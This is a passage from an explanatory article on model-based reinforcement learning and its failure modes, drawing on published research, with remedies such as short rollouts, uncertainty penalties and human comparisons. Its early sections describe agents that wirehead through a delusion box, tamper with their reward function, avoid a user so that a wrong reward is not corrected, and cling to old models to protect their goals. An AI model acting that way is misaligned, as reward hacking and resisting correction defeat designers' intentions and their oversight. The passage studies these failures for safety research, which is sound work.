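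A reinforcement learning agent can use the box to set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), since the agent's average reward can't exceed 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, being more than two-thirds sure that the box exists is enough.

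Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box. One seeks a goal defined by its observations and can feed itself observations that satisfy the goal. The other tries to predict its observations correctly and can make them easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box consistently, because it can learn little from inputs it has programmed itself.

These arguments assume ideal agents that no computer could fully implement and that have explored enough to be confident the box exists. The utility of the three agents that use the box also depends on what they observe. Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with supporting arguments, which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs.

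The reinforcement learning agent with the box correctly predicts that the box will produce a reward of 1, so it has no false belief about its reward. Correcting its model would not change its behavior, because it pursues the reward signal itself, while its designers wanted what the signal was supposed to measure.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a way to avoid this. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the states of that model. In one of the paper's two examples, the environment contains a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. If it observes the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations,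 it can only guess, for an average of 0.5. Its model predicts this lower score, so the agent doesn't overwrite its observations.

The proposal requires designers to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, for example as "John Smith is healthy". The agent must then find something in the model that fits the description, and it may find nothing. The environment must also be partly unpredictable, because an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment can work out the state without observing it, so it loses nothing by corrupting its observations. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

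*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that defining utility over states does not necessarily prevent self-deception, because the state of the world includes what the agent has done to its own sensors. If the utility of a state is the reward the agent observes there, utility is highest in states where the agent has fixed that reward at 1. Hibbard replied that his functions were different in spirit. His examples support him because they score the agent on variables outside its sensors, but the protection then comes from choosing the right variables, not simply from using a model.

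Hibbard's agent can still fail through false belief. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), he gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The person's goal was harmless, and a correct model would have prevented the accident.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent may also be able to change the function that computes its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the function is corrected. The agent can also change the function's settings itself by stepping on certain squares.

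| How the agent judges its plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will observe | Makes both objects pay, and collects both |
| By its current function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current function, ignoring later changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| By the intended reward, which it tries to learn from a user it knows to be reliable | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

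The second and third agents simulate possible futures and score them with their current reward function, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. A future in which a new function gives more reward for the same events therefore scores no higher. The second agent also predicts that a different function would change its later actions, so it has a reason to protect its current one, even though that function is wrong.

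For these two agents, the analysis depends on assumptions about the reward function:

- It affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change it to persuade others that it will cooperate.
- It gives no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the second agent might change it to see how the user reacts. The third agent doesn't need this assumption.
- It scores states of the world, not future versions of the function itself.

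The fourth agent treats its idea of the reward as a belief that the user can correct. For this to work, the designers must specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. If they get that relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

The second and fourth agents therefore differ in how they treat their function. One protects it as a goal, and the other seeks evidence that might change it. The correction test couldn't detect this difference for predicted reward. Dreamer 3 fits neither description fully, because its training corrects the reward predictor but its policy gets no reward for finding out where the predictor is wrong.

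Everitt and colleagues also found that correcting a model can accidentally change an agent's goal. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that a box is full as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that uses these numbers would now favour the opposite outcome, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that anticipated this might try to keep its old model, including any errors in it. To correct a model safely, engineers have to retrain whatever uses its latent states or ensure that the states keep their meaning. Dreamer 3 trains its reward predictor together with the rest of the model, which reduces this risk.

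Hibbard points out another difference between changing a model and changing a goal. An agent can use its present utility function to look ahead and judge whether a new one would serve its present aims. It can't judge a more accurate model this way, because it would have to rely on the old model's predictions. Instead, it has to check which model better explains what has already happened.

### Whether descriptions and goals arise together

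In all these arguments, an agent's goals are separate from its description of the world. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that the two arise together. They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that people group things by the purposes they serve. For example, someone who wants to drink sees objects of many shapes as cups, although nothing else makes them alike.

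Amir and colleagues define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that rank equally form one *telic state*. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there are in the same state. If she also wants coffee on the way, routes that pass her café are in a different state from routes that don't. Changing her goal therefore changes the set of states, not just the values assigned to them.

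This proposal fits MuZero, which learns its latent states from rewards, values and policies, better than it fits Dreamer, which also learns to reconstruct images. It also implies a limit to the correction test. If a robot represented the vault and the empty room only by their rewards, its engineers couldn't correct its prediction of where the short way leads without also changing how much reward it predicts there.

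False beliefs and different goals are still distinct in this framework. To work out which experiences a policy will produce, the agent needs a model of how its environment responds. Amir and colleagues assume for simplicity that this model is fixed, and leave aside how the agent acquires it. If the model is wrong, the agent will mispredict the experiences its policies produce. The robot could then rank every possible experience as its designers would, and still take the short way because it expected to find 10 there.

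## Ways to limit the effect of model errors

A robot might take a shorter route because its model wrongly predicts a reward of 10 in an empty room. A better model would prevent this, but the robot's engineers may not know the model is wrong, because they can't check every prediction in advance. They can still limit the harm by running the model for fewer steps, comparing its predictions with the world more often, or discouraging the robot from relying on uncertain predictions. Other methods try to find and correct the errors, using new experience or people's judgements.

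### Short rollouts from real states

Stopping each rollout early helps keep errors from compounding. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) does this with model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent stores the states it visits in the real environment. To practise, it picks stored states at random, runs the model for k steps from each one, and trains its policy on the resulting rollouts. This replaces a few long rollouts from the beginning of a task with many short ones that start throughout it. Dyna's practice corresponds to k = 1, and Dreamer's short rollouts also start from real experience.

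The method assumes that the model is accurate for a few steps from familiar states. To find the best k, Janner and colleagues worked out how far the policy's real return can fall below the return that such rollouts predict. Their limit simplifies to

2r_max / (1 − γ) × [γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m]

where r_max is the largest reward, ε_π is how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the first term, because more of the behaviour comes from the new policy, but they increase the second. Another step improves the guarantee as long as γᵏ ε_π is larger than ε_m. With a discount of 0.99 and a model error half the size of the policy change, the best length is 69 steps.

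An earlier version of the analysis used the model's error under the old policy and added 2ε_π to allow for the change in policy. That sum is always larger than γᵏ ε_π, so the best rollout length k was 0, which means never using the model. Janner and colleagues then measured how the error grows as the policy changes, and found that it grows more slowly with more training data. This gave them a reason to use the model, but they chose the rollout lengths by experiment.

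MBPO builds on SAC, a model-free method. On a simulated four-legged robot, it did as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, MBPO did best when the rollout length k rose gradually from 1 to 15 steps, though keeping k at 1 preserved much of the benefit. The model was still accurate enough to learn from with 200-step rollouts, but the policy did worse than with shorter ones, and learning failed at 500 steps. MBPO also updates its policy far more often per real step than SAC normally does. When Janner and colleagues updated SAC about as often without the model, it learned only slightly faster.

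"When to Trust Your Model", the paper that introduced MBPO, also checked for model exploitation, which would make predicted returns higher than real ones. For the hopping robot, predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and in the other environments the model tended to underestimate the real return. But MBPO also uses several models and keeps collecting real data, so the result doesn't show how well short rollouts work alone.

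Short rollouts rely on a learned value function to estimate the rewards after step k, and that function can also be wrong. They don't shorten the effective horizon in the safe-horizon formula, because the discount stays the same. They also don't protect against a large error in the first few steps, such as the robot's false reward of 10.

Once the model is reliable enough, the training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the method by adapting the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is accurate.

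### Replanning after every real step

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reduces the computation needed for model predictive control, in which an agent plans again after every action. The planner runs the policy forward in the model to get five candidate plans. It then adjusts each plan's actions in the direction that most increases the predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best plan. With three-step plans, each decision takes 15 evaluations of the model, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner that Dream-MPC replaced.

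Spieler and Behnke also added the planner to the original Dreamer, which otherwise acts without looking ahead. The average score rose from 751 to 836 on a running task and from 182 to 298 on a hopping task. An earlier planner that looked only one step ahead did worse than Dreamer's policy alone on three of the four tasks. But in another test, longer plans lowered performance on some tasks, possibly because the model was less accurate over more steps than it had trained on.

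To check for model exploitation, they compared predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, using three trained agents and ten episodes each. They describe the differences as "quite small" and plot them without stating a figure. They suggest that short plans and constant replanning may be the reason, but the check has several limits:

- It covers one task, on which the agent averaged only 147 points out of 1,000, so it reveals little about situations with high rewards.
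- An average difference can hide overestimates and underestimates that cancel out.
- There was no version that replanned less often, so the effect of replanning remains unknown.

Replanning helps only if the agent notices an error while it can still correct for it. If a robot at a fork wrongly expects a vault at the end of the short path, it sees the empty room after one step and can replan, but by then it can no longer take the long path. Unless the robot also updates its model after the visit, it will make the same mistake the next time it reaches the fork.

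### Penalties for uncertainty

A penalty for uncertainty targets predictions that are likely to be wrong, whereas short rollouts and replanning apply equally to all predictions. The penalty requires an estimate of the model's error, which usually comes from an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, designed a penalty for agents that learn only from recordings and so can't discover errors by acting. It changes each imagined reward to

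r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the real error and λ is large enough, every policy does at least as well in the real environment as in the penalised model.

That guarantee can require a very large penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and a model that misplaces 1% of the probability, the penalty would be 0.99 per step, which cancels almost any reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand and use an estimate of u that has no guarantee. Each network in their ensemble predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the width of the widest range. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this penalty ensemble disagreement, but it doesn't measure how much the networks' predictions differ. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement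 learning* (2024) points out that Yu and colleagues tried only this measure and that researchers have since tested others.

Suppose the robot knows the long way well, so its value stays at 4.5, while a penalty applies to the false payoff on the short way:

- penalty of 6: 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 4.6
- penalty of 7: 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 7) = 3.7

With a penalty of 6 the robot still takes the short way, and with a penalty of 7 it takes the long way. The engineers can't use this calculation to choose the strength, because they don't know that the payoff is false.

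MOReL, another method from 2020, bars uncertain regions instead of penalizing them. As Yu and colleagues describe it, an imagined rollout ends when the uncertainty passes a fixed threshold. If the uncertainty on the short way passes that threshold before the false payoff, the rollout never reaches the payoff, and the short way is worth at most 1 however large the payoff is. The drawback is that the agent can't plan a route that crosses a short uncertain stretch and returns to familiar ground, as it could with a penalty.

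Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots. On 11 of them, it scored higher on average than MBPO, which has no penalty. It did worse on recordings from a single half-trained policy, which contain little variety. On one of these sets, from a walking task, it scored 17.8, while a model-free method that stays close to the recorded behaviour scored 81.3.

MOPO was more useful when the task differed from the recorded one. In one test, the recordings showed a robot running, and the agent had to learn to jump while running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 points on the new task. MOPO reached 4,017, MBPO 2,971, and the best model-free method 1,070. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the same kind of penalty to train policies for real robots from recordings.

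The penalty also deters good actions, because it depends on how uncertain a prediction is, not on whether it is false. If the payoff of 10 were real but unfamiliar, a penalty of 7 would still make the robot take the long way, and it would earn 5.5 less. Something similar may have happened when Spieler and Behnke added an uncertainty penalty to a trained agent called TD-MPC2. On a task where a humanoid robot has to reach a point with its hand, the agent's average score fell from 5,037 to 399.

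### Exploring where the agent can recover

An agent that avoids places where its model is uncertain collects no data there, so the model stays wrong. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a cautious main policy to do the task and a second policy, the explorer, to visit uncertain places from which the main policy could recover.

Their agents learn by imitating an expert, without a task reward. A network called a discriminator gives each imagined step a score D for how much it resembles the expert's behaviour. U is the disagreement within an ensemble. The two policies train on different imagined rewards:

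- main policy: D − 10U
- explorer: D + 10U × G

G, a number between 0 and 1, estimates whether the agent can recover. To calculate it, the method runs the main policy for five more steps from the last state of the explorer's imagined rollout. G is high if the behaviour looks expert-like again during the last three of those steps. In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer acts for 150, in 15 bursts of ten. The finished agent uses only the main policy.

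An unfamiliar room would be worth exploring if the robot could get back to the corridor. One visit could correct the false payoff of 10, and the robot would no longer need a penalty there. A shaft with no way out would get a low G no matter how uncertain the model was about it.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with CMIL, which trains the same kind of cautious policy but has no explorer. They gave both methods the same number of real steps. In one test, they added a delay that had not occurred in training.

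| Success (%) | CMIL | With explorer | CMIL, delay | With explorer, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 100 | 100 | 95 | 96.7 |
| Close a tap | 30 | 70 | 5 | 85 |
| Press a handle | 75 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Use a hammer | 0 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| U-shaped maze | 40 | 45 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| Point maze | 41.3 | 100 | 30.3 | 100 |

The gains were large on two tasks and small or absent on most others, and each figure averages only three training runs. Under a different disturbance, success with the hammer fell from 10% to 3.9%. Removing G made the explorer go wherever the model was uncertain and worsened later performance, most clearly in the point maze and on a walking task.

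The main weakness is that G comes from the same world model whose errors the explorer is supposed to find, and that model could wrongly predict a way out of the shaft. Chen and colleagues found that predicted recovery was strongly correlated with real recovery, but they acknowledge that the estimate needs to be more reliable far from the existing data. G also does not measure safety, because an agent could damage something and still return to expert-like behaviour. The explorer also makes the system larger and increases the computation needed to train it.

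### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can also find errors by checking what a model imagines before an agent acts on it. In 2020, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues proposed asking people to judge imagined behaviour so that an agent could learn what those people wanted. Bhamidipaty and colleagues write that a more recent method, Sim-OPRL, also uses such judgements to learn a reward but leaves the predicted dynamics unchanged. Their own method, RENEW, uses judgements to correct the dynamics. With RENEW, people judge which of two imagined events is more realistic, because people asked to judge success may favour a route that goes through a wall.

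RENEW starts with a trained ensemble of three models and repeats these steps:

1. Measure how much the models disagree about each starting state.
2. Choose starting states at random, favouring those with the most disagreement, and imagine several results of an action.
3. Ask which result is the most realistic.
4. Train the models to give the preferred results a higher probability.

For a single step, training treats the probability that a person prefers result A to result B as p_A / (p_A + p_B), where p_A and p_B are the model's probabilities for the two results. Suppose the model gives 90% to a robot passing through a wall and 10% to the wall stopping it. The formula then gives a 10% chance that a person will call the second result more realistic. If the person does, training raises the model's probability for that result.

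A comparison contains much less information than an observed result. Models that learned only from comparisons needed about a million of them to match models trained on 1,000 real steps. At ten seconds each, a million comparisons would take one person nearly 2,800 hours. Repairing an existing model takes far fewer comparisons. The following table shows the share of correct predictions in mazes after 1,600 comparisons, which would take about four and a half hours at the same speed.

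| Correct predictions (%) | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 83.8 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Starting states chosen evenly | 89.7 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 93.2 |
| RENEW | 96.5 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 94.9 |

Choosing which states to ask about can also keep training from making the model worse. In Sokoban, training on 100,000 comparisons from evenly chosen states raised the model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, perhaps because it overwrote predictions that were already right. RENEW lowered the error to 0.026. But in two control tasks with continuous states, choosing states evenly worked better than RENEW in the standard setting, and disagreement between the models was a less reliable sign of error.

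In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics made every comparison instead of a person, so the results don't show how well RENEW copes with human mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also didn't train policies in the repaired models, so it is unknown whether agents trained in them would have earned more real reward.

### Which errors each remedy catches

| Remedy | Errors it limits | Errors it can miss |
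|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts | Small errors that build up over many steps | A large error in the first few steps |
| Replanning | Errors the agent sees in time to change course | A wrong action it can't undo |
| Uncertainty penalty or barred region | Errors where the ensemble signals uncertainty | Errors the ensemble makes with confidence |
| Exploring where recovery is possible | Errors near the expert's behaviour | Errors far from it |
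| Human comparisons | Events that look impossible, such as passing through a wall | Plausible events that are false |

The robot's false reward belongs in the last column of the table's last row. Someone who watches the robot enter a room and collect a reward of 10 sees nothing unrealistic unless they know the room is empty.

An ensemble can miss the same error if its models agree. Suppose five models predict the payoff, which is really 0. If they predict 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is about 5.7. A penalty of 1.2 times the standard deviation lowers the value of the short way to 3.9, and the robot takes the long way. If they predict 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation is about 0.6. The same penalty leaves the short way at 9.3, so the robot takes it.

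Each model's prediction is the true value plus an error that all the models share and an error of its own. The shared error moves every prediction by the same amount, so it doesn't change the differences between them, and adding more models of the same kind doesn't reveal it. Shared errors are likely when the models have the same design and learn from the same recordings. For example, if every recorded room with a red door gave a reward of 10, all the models may predict 10 for a room with a red door and no reward.

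Spieler and Behnke measured how well disagreement indicates error in one difficult task, making a simulated dog run. The rank correlation between the disagreement among five value networks and the size of their error was between 0.46 and 0.68, depending on how the agent chose its actions. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means both measures rank the episodes in the same order. Disagreement was therefore informative but left many errors undetected.

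Chen and colleagues' explorer and RENEW both use disagreement to decide where to look, so combining them with a disagreement penalty gives little extra protection against a shared error. Dreamer 4's penalty for moving away from human play and MuZero's policy prior don't depend on disagreement, so they can keep an agent away from a shared error, but only if it involves actions the agent would rarely take anyway.

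Engineers can detect an error that all the models share by comparing predicted returns with actual ones, but only after the robot has made the mistake. After one trip down the short way, for example, the robot gets a return of 1, whereas all five models predicted 10.
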